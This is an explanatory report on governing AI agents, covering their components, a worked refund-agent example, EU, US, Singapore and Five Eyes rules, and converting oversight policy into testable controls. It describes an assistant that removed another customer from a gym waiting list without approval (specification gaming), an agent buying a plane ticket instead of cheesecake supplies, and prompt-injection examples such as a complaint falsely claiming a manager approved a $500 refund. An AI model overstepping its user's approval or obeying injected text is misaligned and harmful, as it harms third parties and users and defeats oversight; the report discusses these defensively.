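# Governing the development of AI agents: engineering practice, public policy and accountability

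## What AI agents are and the three levels at which their development is governed

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal someone has set. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent connects the model to other software, so the model's output can change a file, send a message or make a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work. Governing the development of an agent means deciding what it may do, who must approve its actions, how its builders test it and who steps in when it goes wrong. Governments, company leaders and the engineers who build the agent each make some of these decisions.

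A generative AI system can draw up a travel itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 scholarly papers. The boundary is not always so clear. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that experts have no agreed definition and relies on common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. An earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023), treats the matter as one of degree, based on how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how much it does without supervision. Thinking in degrees is more practical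 for a company, because a chatbot that gains one new tool, such as access to the payment system, can need much closer control whether or not the company calls it an agent.

The OpenAI paper was also an early attempt to list what the people responsible for agents should do. It proposed seven practices: check that the agent suits the task, restrict its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious default behaviour, let users see what it is doing, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to a responsible person, and keep the ability to switch it off. Under each practice, Shavit and colleagues listed questions they could not answer, such as how to keep people from approving actions without properly reviewing them. They did not cover how to protect agents from hijacking by attackers, which they expected to require new practices. Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered grants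 of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects and safety of agents.

Governments took up the subject in 2026. Singapore launched its framework on 22 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as meant for organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. IMDA issued a revised version on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) the same month, co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

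### The parts of an agent

IMDA lists eight components of an AI agent. The model interprets input and produces the next step. Instructions set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory holds information from earlier in the task or from past conversations. Planning and reasoning is the model's trained ability to break a goal into steps. Tools are the functions, such as searching a database, writing a file or making a payment, through which an agent affects anything outside itself. Protocols are standard formats for communicating with tools and other agents. The last two components are for safety. Controls restrict what the agent can see, use or do, and include any requirement that a person approve an action. Logging and monitoring record what happened, so that people can find faults and trace responsibility.

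The five-country guidance names many of the same parts. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, adding tools, outside data, memory and planning to a model makes it more capable and also gives attackers more ways in.

Engineers often reduce the list to two items, a model and a harness. This is a useful simplification, though *What is a Harness?* (2026), an introduction for beginners from the software company Earendil, points out that it is one. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. A model may respond differently to the same request, whereas correctly written code applies the same rule every time. The model may therefore fail to follow a limit in its instructions, called a prompt-layer control, but a limit in the harness, called a structural control, holds whatever the model outputs. IMDA favours structural controls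 for higher-risk actions, and sees a place for model-based checks where fixed rules cannot capture the risk, as with harmful content that takes many forms.

Relatively few organisations report examining all these parts together. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviews the reports that 31 organisations filed under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Of the 26 that built or deployed agents, eight described risk assessments that covered the tools, data, memory and connected systems as well as the model. The organisations were describing their own practice, and those that file such reports are probably more careful than most, so the share elsewhere may well be lower.

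### One refund request, step by step

To see how the parts work together, suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. Of these, 900 are for $100 or less and average $30, and the other 100 are for more than $100. The agent takes about eight steps on each request. One customer writes that a $30 kettle arrived cracked.

| Step | What the model does | What ordinary software does |
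|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the message and classes it as a refund request | Identifies the logged-in customer and passes the message to the model with the retailer's instructions |
| 2 | Requests the order record | Checks that the order belongs to this customer, then fetches it |
| 3 | Requests the delivery record | Fetches the date and status from the carrier |
| 4 | Searches for the retailer's terms on damaged goods | Returns the current text |
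| 5 | Writes to the customer asking for a photograph | Sends the message and stores the reply |
| 6 | Judges whether the photograph and the story fit the terms, and settles on a full refund | Records the decision and the reasons the model gave |
| 7 | Requests a payment of $30 | Checks the amount against the price paid and the agent's permissions, then pays or refuses |
| 8 | Writes a reply to the customer | Sends the reply, closes the case and saves the log |

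The model can access the order database and the payment system only through the harness. At each step, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as an order number. The harness reads that text, runs the tool or blocks the call, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This repeats until the case closes.

The model makes its hardest judgement at step 6, and the refund is paid at step 7. A fixed rule in the software at step 7 can block a $300 refund on a $30 kettle every time, however the model came to request it. But the rule cannot tell whether the kettle was cracked, so it misses a false claim for the right amount. The retailer therefore still depends on the model's judgement for every refund that falls within the rules. With about 8,000 steps a day, the retailer also cannot expect its staff to follow each one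 as it happens.

### What an agent can do, and whether anyone can undo it

An agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, is one of two properties that largely determine how much harm it can cause. It depends on the agent's tools and its permissions to use them. An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment, can't affect anything outside it. An agent with access to company systems may only be able to read records, or may also be able to change them, and one with access to external services can affect other people's systems. IMDA singles out computer-use agents, which operate a screen, keyboard and browser much as a person would. Their action-space is hard to list because one tool lets them do nearly everything a person could do at the same machine.

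Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal. It depends on whether the instructions prescribe each step or leave the plan open, and on how much people are involved. Their involvement ranges from approving every action to inspecting the records after the agent has worked alone. Many arrangements fall in between, with approval required only at important points, such as a payment above a set amount.

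An agent can have a great deal of autonomy but a small action-space, or the reverse. In an example from IMDA, a programming agent can search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step. The retailer's agent has a fairly small action-space, since it can read orders and pay refunds but cannot alter prices or delivery addresses. It has considerable autonomy, however, because it chooses which records to consult and decides when it has enough information.

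Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how much effort or money that takes. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it. An email to an outside party is harder to take back, and a sale or contract creates obligations that correcting the database does not remove. A retailer that issues a mistaken refund can amend its own records in seconds, but it may need the customer's cooperation to recover the money.

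This is the main reason a wrong action differs from a wrong answer. If a chatbot tells a customer that she is owed $300, an employee can still correct the mistake before any money moves, though she may already have relied on the answer. If an agent pays her $300, the mistake has taken effect before anyone reads the log. Errors can also affect later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, leading to supply-chain orders that are far too large or too small.

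In August 2026, ABC News reported on an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which drew attention to the report, classes such behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The assistant achieved its user's stated goal but harmed someone who had never dealt with it, so a team that tests only whether its agent completes the task would miss this kind of failure.

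### Hostile text, shared connections and groups of agents

A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by placing text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from its owner. For example, a customer could add a line to a complaint stating that a manager has already approved a $500 refund. Australia's cyber agency considers the weakness unfixable and urges controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. If that is right, a developer should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the model can reach when they do. The price check at step 7 would stop the $500 refund for the kettle.

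Agents also need a way to connect to their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic, is a common standard for those connections, so teams don't have to write a new one for every tool. The program at the other end, called an MCP server, may come from a third party, and IMDA warns that untrusted servers may contain code that steals the user's data. It also points out that a layer between the agent and the company's systems is a good place to log traffic, filter out sensitive data and admit only approved servers.

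Some systems contain several agents, which may work one after another, under a supervising agent, or at the same time, handing tasks to each other as needed. Dividing the work lets developers give each agent narrower permissions than a single agent would require, but the agents can still conflict. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent might pass its own tests, and the conflict would appear only when both were running.

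### Who builds, supplies and uses an agent

An agent is rarely the work of one organisation. The model developer trains the language model. A platform provider offers the service on which others build and run agents, and tool providers supply connections to services such as payment systems or search. The system builder assembles these into a working agent, the deployer puts it to use, and the end user works with it or receives its service. In the refund example, the retailer's own engineers build the agent, so the retailer is both system builder and deployer, and its customers are the end users. If the retailer had bought a finished agent, it would still be the deployer but would probably see less of how the agent works.

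These names vary between documents. Shavit and colleagues list only three main parties (model developer, system deployer and user). Their system deployer both builds and operates the larger system, so the retailer would have one role in their scheme instead of the two it has in Singapore's. The difference matters when a contract or guideline places a duty on "the deployer".

The number of parties also makes it hard to say who should have prevented a mistake. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld the authority to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent, so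 each can blame the others. How the law divides responsibility among them is a separate matter, but the example shows why an organisation should decide in advance which safeguards it is responsible for.

### Three levels of decision

A "policy-level" question about agents may concern government policy or company policy. The difference matters because a company cannot exempt itself from a law by changing its own policy, though it can forbid things the law allows. Engineers also use the word in another sense. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy is a formal rule that a program called a policy engine applies to the sequence of steps an agent takes.

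Public rules are the laws, official guidance and published standards that come from outside the organisation, whether binding or voluntary. Organisational policy is what the organisation's leaders decide for all its agents about permitted uses, limits on risk and who must approve what. Development practice is how the team designs, builds, tests, releases and changes a particular agent.

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) pictures a similar arrangement as an hourglass. Requirements from the surrounding world enter at the top, pass through the organisation in the narrow middle, and reach individual AI systems at the bottom. The organisation usually has to adapt these requirements before it can use them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that existing standards supply aims and a structure for managing risk, but no rules that a machine could execute while an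 agent runs.

The refund agent requires a decision at each level. At the level of public rules, IMDA's guidance recommends human approval before irreversible actions and gives payments as an example. Taken literally, that would require a person to approve all 1,000 refunds a day. As organisational policy, the retailer's leaders might decide that a person must approve only refunds above $100. Staff would then review 100 requests a day, and the company would accept paying out about $27,000 a day in smaller refunds that nobody has checked beforehand. The development team decides how to enforce the limit and what the reviewer sees. It could write the limit into the model's instructions or, better, build it into the payment tool. The retailer's leaders should set the limit because officials in Singapore cannot know what the company can afford to lose, and its engineers should not decide that for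 the company.

IMDA's illustration divides roles inside a company in much the same way. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access, while product teams handle design, testing and monitoring. Security teams contribute to both kinds of work, since they write baseline protections that product teams adapt to each agent. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, which built an agent system to draft internal reports, a "use case owner" confirms that the business need is legitimate and is accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the development group chooses the model, writes the prompts and configures the tools.

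The line is hardest to maintain when a technical choice changes what the agent can do. An engineer who connects the refund agent to a general email tool, perhaps only to send receipts, has enabled it to write to anyone. This seemingly routine change widens the agent's action-space beyond anything the leaders considered when they approved it. The hourglass model addresses this by sending information upwards as well as downwards, so that the organisation keeps an overview of its systems. A sensible rule for agents is that the team may change how an agent does its approved job, but a new tool or wider permission needs approval from whoever approved the job.

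## Which laws, standards and guidance apply to a team building agents

Few of the public documents on AI agents are legally binding, and legislators wrote most of the binding laws without agents in mind. To know its obligations, a team has to find out whether each document covers its product and what happens if the team doesn't comply.

How far a document binds a team depends on what kind of document it is. An authority can enforce a binding law with fines or orders. Supervisory guidance sets out what a regulator expects of the firms it supervises, such as banks. A voluntary framework is advice from a public body. A technical standard contains requirements that organisations may choose to adopt, often because a customer asks them to. An industry profile adapts a general framework to one technology, and may come from a group with no public authority.

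The guidance on agents from the cyber security agencies of five countries is not law, but it may influence what regulators expect and what industry standards contain, according to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm also suggests that companies consider the guidance when they manage risk through contracts, so a developer could find one of its recommendations included as a term in a customer's contract.

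The table lists the main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument and force | Whom it addresses | What triggers it | What it asks of a developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding law) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Sale or use in the EU, then the system's purpose and its contact with people | Avoid prohibited practices, disclose that the agent is AI, and meet further duties if the use is high-risk | Which tools, spending limits and approvals an ordinary agent should have |
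| EU General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (binding law) | Organisations that handle personal data | Handling data about people in the EU | Have a lawful reason, use no more data than necessary, keep it secure | How to apply this when the agent chooses which data to consult |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 (binding law) | Large developers of frontier models | Training a very large model, and high revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Most of what other companies build on those models |
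| SR 26-2 (supervisory guidance) | US banks | Use of models in banking | Manage the risk of faulty or misused models | Generative and agentic AI, which it excludes |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (voluntary framework) | Organisations that build or buy agents | The organisation's choice | Limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls, inform users | How much risk is acceptable |
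| Five-country guidance (voluntary framework) | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | The organisation's choice, or a contract | Consider more than 100 security recommendations | Harms unrelated to security |
| NIST's control overlays for agents (technical guidelines, in preparation) | Organisations that use NIST's security controls | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | The controls themselves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (technical standard) | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | The organisation's choice, or a contract | Run a management system for AI | What a particular agent may do |
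| UC Berkeley's agentic profile (industry profile) | Model developers, vendors, buyers and users | The organisation's choice | Increase oversight as autonomy increases | How to measure several of the risks it names |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The Act does not use the word "agent", and the legal publisher Conventus Law reports that the European Commission considered but decided against adding agent-specific concepts through the Digital Omnibus, this year's amending law. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16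 November as one possible subject for its future advice.

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), and it can also be a deployer. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output there, although incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

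The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine practices that are illegal for any AI system. Harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and the Commission says developers may need to build in safeguards against both. These bans have applied since February 2025.

Most developers of customer-facing agents will be more affected by Article 50, the transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), these rules cover agents that deal with people while making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. An exception applies where the agent is obviously artificial, but the Commission reads it narrowly. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency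 guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) quotes the test as "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the expected audience. The law firm Covington noted of the draft guidelines that online helpdesk chatbots may fail this test. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though an agent that deals with vulnerable people may have to repeat it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

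A developer cannot always predict whether an agent will meet a person. An agent that browses the web to arrange a delivery might fill in a form or might end up in a chat with a human employee. The Commission wants developers to design such an agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Conventus Law regards this as expanding the Act, from requiring disclosure where contact is certain to requiring it where contact is plausible. The objection has some weight, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a developer would take a considerable risk by relying on it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the guidelines as intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, and adding a line of disclosure takes very little effort.

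Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. For agents, this covers content that a person will see or hear, but not intermediate steps such as a database query the agent writes. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission published the final *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in English on 20 July, and its official page offered other language versions by 5 November.

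### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy testing. A system can qualify as high-risk under product safety law, for example when an agent controls a safety function in a machine that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also qualify under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

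A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list, which is exhaustive. Under essential services, for example, the list covers decisions on public benefits, credit scoring of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

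Human review does not change the classification. An agent that ranks job applicants is still high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking. The provider can claim an exemption if it shows that the system does not profile people and meets a condition such as performing only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent collects job applications, another extracts qualifications and a third ranks the candidates, the provider cannot exempt the first two just because their tasks are minor.

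Developers of general-purpose agents have a harder problem. If a company sells an office agent that can "handle any task" and never consistently rules out high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose under the draft would include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising encouraged them. A customer can also acquire a provider's duties, for example by adapting a general agent to screen job applicants.

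The emphasis on intended purpose suits software with one fixed function better than it suits an agent that chooses its own steps, because an agent with a broad set of tools may do things its provider never described. The draft gives providers a reason to keep the description and the action space closely matched, but an agent's tools may still allow far more than the documents mention.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product safety law. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, with the final version due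 by the end of the year. Certain deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027. A team that starts building a recruitment agent today should plan for these duties anyway, because the agent will probably still be in use when they begin.

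### Data protection and Chinese rules

An agent that handles customers' names, orders or messages processes personal data, so in Europe the GDPR applies whatever the AI Act requires. It requires organisations to have a lawful reason for using the data, to use no more than they need and to keep it secure. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These rules are difficult to apply when the agent chooses which records to read, because the developer cannot list them exactly in advance.

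Data protection regulators have begun to comment on agents, but mostly without setting new requirements. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes a note that the French data protection authority, CNIL, published with the country's AI and Digital Council on 20 July 2026. The note identifies where the GDPR may be hard to apply to agents and suggests legal and technical remedies. It does not set definitive expectations or promise further guidance. Britain's ICO and Spain's AEPD have also published commentary on agents. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that the Dutch authority has warned users and organisations about the risks of giving agents private or confidential data. A team can use these publications to find likely problems, but its legal duty still comes from the GDPR.

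China's general rules on generative AI can apply to an agent even if they do not mention agents. Interim measures in force since August 2023 cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese regulators often add rules for particular uses of AI, so a team planning to serve customers there should check for newer ones before launch.

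### US laws on frontier models and guidance for banks

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

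These laws apply to very few builders of agents. California's definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26 computing operations in training, which only a small number of companies can afford. A retailer with more than $500 million in revenue does not become a frontier developer by connecting another company's model to its payment system. The laws can still help the retailer indirectly, because before choosing a model its team can read the safety framework that the model's developer has had to publish.

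Bank regulators have long told banks how to manage the risks of the models they use. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC jointly issued new guidance on the subject, SR 26-2. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that its third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators also state that each institution remains responsible for governing systems outside the guidance. A bank that builds a payment agent is therefore accountable for controlling it, but the guidance gives it no agent-specific instructions. The bank could voluntarily apply the same methods to its agents, but they are meant for more predictable models and may not be enough.

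### Why US documents now use the term "super intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Anyone looking for federal documents on agents therefore needs to know the new terms. Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, but in a federal document it may now simply mean AI, and an "SI agent" may be an ordinary program that answers customers' emails.

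The change of name leaves existing legal definitions the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella reported that the term's meaning was still causing confusion and that some agencies continued to write "AI" (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

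The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes many widely used security guidelines, has renamed current projects but left its older publications unchanged, so readers may need to search for both "AI agent" and "SI agent". A single NIST web page may contain both terms.

### What NIST has published on agents

NIST's work on agents is still mostly preparation. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched on 17 February 2026. Through it, NIST wants to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols that let agents work together, and advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation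 by 2 April, and planned meetings with particular sectors from April. It promised guidelines in the announcement but imposed no requirements on developers.

A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, may eventually be more directly useful to engineers. It was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. The project proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

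NIST has not yet listed a draft for either of these. It published a concept paper for the whole project in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) in January 2026. A team building an agent now can use the general catalogue and decide for itself which controls fit, but it cannot truthfully tell a customer that its agent meets NIST's overlay for agents.

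### Government advice from Singapore and the five-country group

Singapore's framework is the broadest of the government documents on agents. Its four parts cover limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of end users. Version 1.5, from May 2026, added risks that arise between agents, a comparison of structural and prompt-layer controls, and advice on managing changes. IMDA describes the framework as a living document, so further changes are likely and teams should check which version they are reading. At the launch in January, MDDI announced that guidelines on testing agents were also being prepared.

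The five-country guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is narrower because it focuses on security. It was published on 1 May 2026 and is often called the Five Eyes guidance, after the countries' intelligence alliance. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, it is for organisations considering developing or deploying agents, and for the developers, vendors and operators who secure them. Mayer Brown notes its particular emphasis on critical infrastructure and defence.

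The agencies group the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in building the system, such as untested third-party software or poor separation between its parts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly or when an attacker misleads it, for example through prompt injection.
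- Structural risks come from the many connections between agents, tools and other systems, which give attackers more ways in.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why an agent took an action or whether the result is reliable.

One fault can fall into several categories. If a malicious complaint causes the refund agent to email customer data to a stranger, the injection is a behaviour risk and the unnecessary email tool is a privilege risk. So the categories are more useful as a checklist than for assigning each problem to one team.

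The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations across the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. The agencies want organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to put resilience ahead of efficiency. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the publishers, advises organisations to fit the risks of agents into the security frameworks they already use. This should make the guidance easier to adopt for a company with an established security team, but a small start-up may have to create much of its security framework first. An appendix lists established security practices that the agencies regard as prerequisites for using agents.

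### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Berkeley profile

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, concerns the organisation more than the individual agent. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Organisations can seek certification, but meeting the standard does not by itself satisfy the EU AI Act. The standard can require a retailer to assess the risks of its refund agent and name someone responsible for it, but it does not set a limit on the refunds the agent may pay.

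Joshi and colleagues make the same criticism of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework for AI in general, and of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. One AIUC-1 control requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised actions by agents, but the standard does not prescribe a mechanism for doing so. Joshi and colleagues are proposing such a mechanism, so they have an interest in making this criticism. There is also a good reason to leave the mechanism out of a standard, since a fixed technical method could become obsolete before the next revision.

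The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, is more specific. The 67-page document came out in February 2026 and adapts the four functions of NIST's framework (govern, map, measure and manage) to agents. According to PPC Land, it defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions. The profile also lists separate tasks for model developers, vendors, corporate buyers and end users.

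The profile is not binding, because a university centre cannot oblige a company to do anything, although PPC Land writes that it "mandates" various measures. The profile also acknowledges that people classify agents inconsistently, that many methods of measuring the risks remain immature, and that managing an agent takes more resources than managing a general-purpose model. For most teams, it is probably best used as a source of questions. A company that tried to carry out all of it for a modest internal agent might spend more on controls than the agent could save.

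### What binds the builder of the refund agent

The invented retailer's obligations depend on where it does business. Suppose it is an American company that also sells to customers in the EU, and its own engineers build the refund agent on another company's model. These rules would bind it:

- Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to the retailer as a provider. The agent must tell EU customers that it is AI and that it acts for the retailer. The retailer must also check whether the agent's written replies need machine-readable marks.
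- The AI Act's prohibitions apply too. The retailer could not, for example, design the agent to exploit confused elderly customers and cause them significant financial harm.
- The GDPR covers the names, order histories and photographs of customers in the EU. Refusing a $30 refund is unlikely to count as a significant automated decision, but refusing a much larger claim might.
- Ordinary consumer and payment law applies in each market, even though it may not mention AI. The agent cannot lawfully refuse a refund to which the customer has a legal right.

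None of these laws limits how much an agent may refund without approval. The retailer can therefore set its own limit of $100, as long as customers receive what the law entitles them to.

The following documents would only advise the retailer, unless a contract made them compulsory:

- Singapore's framework and the five-country guidance offer the most direct advice on agents.
- NIST's general framework and security catalogue, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Berkeley profile offer methods that the retailer can adopt in whole or in part.
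- The European Commission's guidelines and the French data protection note help the retailer interpret binding law. The Commission's guidelines deserve more weight, since national authorities are likely to consult them when they enforce the Act.

The state laws on frontier models do not apply because the retailer trains no such model, and SR 26-2 does not apply because the retailer is not a bank. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply because Annex III does not list refunds on ordinary goods. If the agent also judged whether individual customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would probably be high-risk, and the retailer would have to meet those duties from 2 December 2027.

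## Turning a policy requirement into a rule that developers can build and test

The retailer's $100 approval limit comes from a much more general requirement that people should be able to oversee what an AI system does. Turning that requirement into a dollar limit takes several rewrites. Each rewrite makes the requirement more precise but can also lose part of its meaning.

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, interpret its outputs and intervene, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a paper on AI contributions to open-source software. The refund agent is not high-risk, so the retailer can instead start from IMDA's voluntary advice to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". The table starts with that advice and ends with a stored record, and every row after the first is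 invented.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Public wording | Organisations should require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. |
| Organisational policy | A member of the refunds staff must approve any refund above $100 before the agent pays it. The head of customer service owns this limit. |
| Design requirement | The payment tool adds up all refunds on the order, including the new one. If the total is above $100, the tool waits until an authorised employee approves that amount for that order. If the approval system fails, the tool does not pay. |
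| Control | Before each payment, the tool calculates the total and looks for a matching approval. The agent's account can request an approval but cannot grant one. |
| Test | Request $100: the tool pays. Request $100.01: it waits. Request $60 twice on one order: it pays once, then waits. Approve $150 and request $250: it waits. Disconnect the approval system and request $150: it does not pay. |
| Stored evidence | Order 20815. Agent requested $150 at 10:02. Limit in force: $100. Employee 218 approved $150 at 10:09. Tool paid $150 at 10:09. |

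### What each rewrite adds and loses

The policy makes the public wording more specific by setting a payment threshold and assigning responsibility, but it also limits oversight to large payments. If the agent wrongly refuses a $400 claim, the rule doesn't apply because no payment is made, although the customer has lost more than most mistaken payments would cost the retailer. IMDA also suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour. The retailer might reasonably decide not to review every refusal in advance, but it should explain in its policy how staff will find wrongful refusals.

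The design requirement defines "a refund above $100" by a running total. Otherwise, an agent could pay $300 as three refunds of $100 without breaking the rule. Requiring the tool not to pay when the approval system fails follows another of IMDA's suggestions. The team can still overlook another way for the agent to compensate customers. If the agent can also issue store vouchers through a different tool, it could give a customer a $300 voucher without anyone's approval, even though the refund limit works as designed. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on measuring what agent systems are able to do, makes the general point that review steps describe how a system is meant to operate, but a control limits an agent's authority only if it changes which outcomes are possible or who must take part in producing them.

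A test checks a rule against cases with known right answers. It can show that the payment tool waits for a person, but not that the person thinks before approving. The stored record has the same weakness. It shows that employee 218 approved the refund after seven minutes, but not whether she opened the customer's photograph. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* cites an industry analysis that found the AI Act does not define the difference between meaningful oversight and rubber-stamping.

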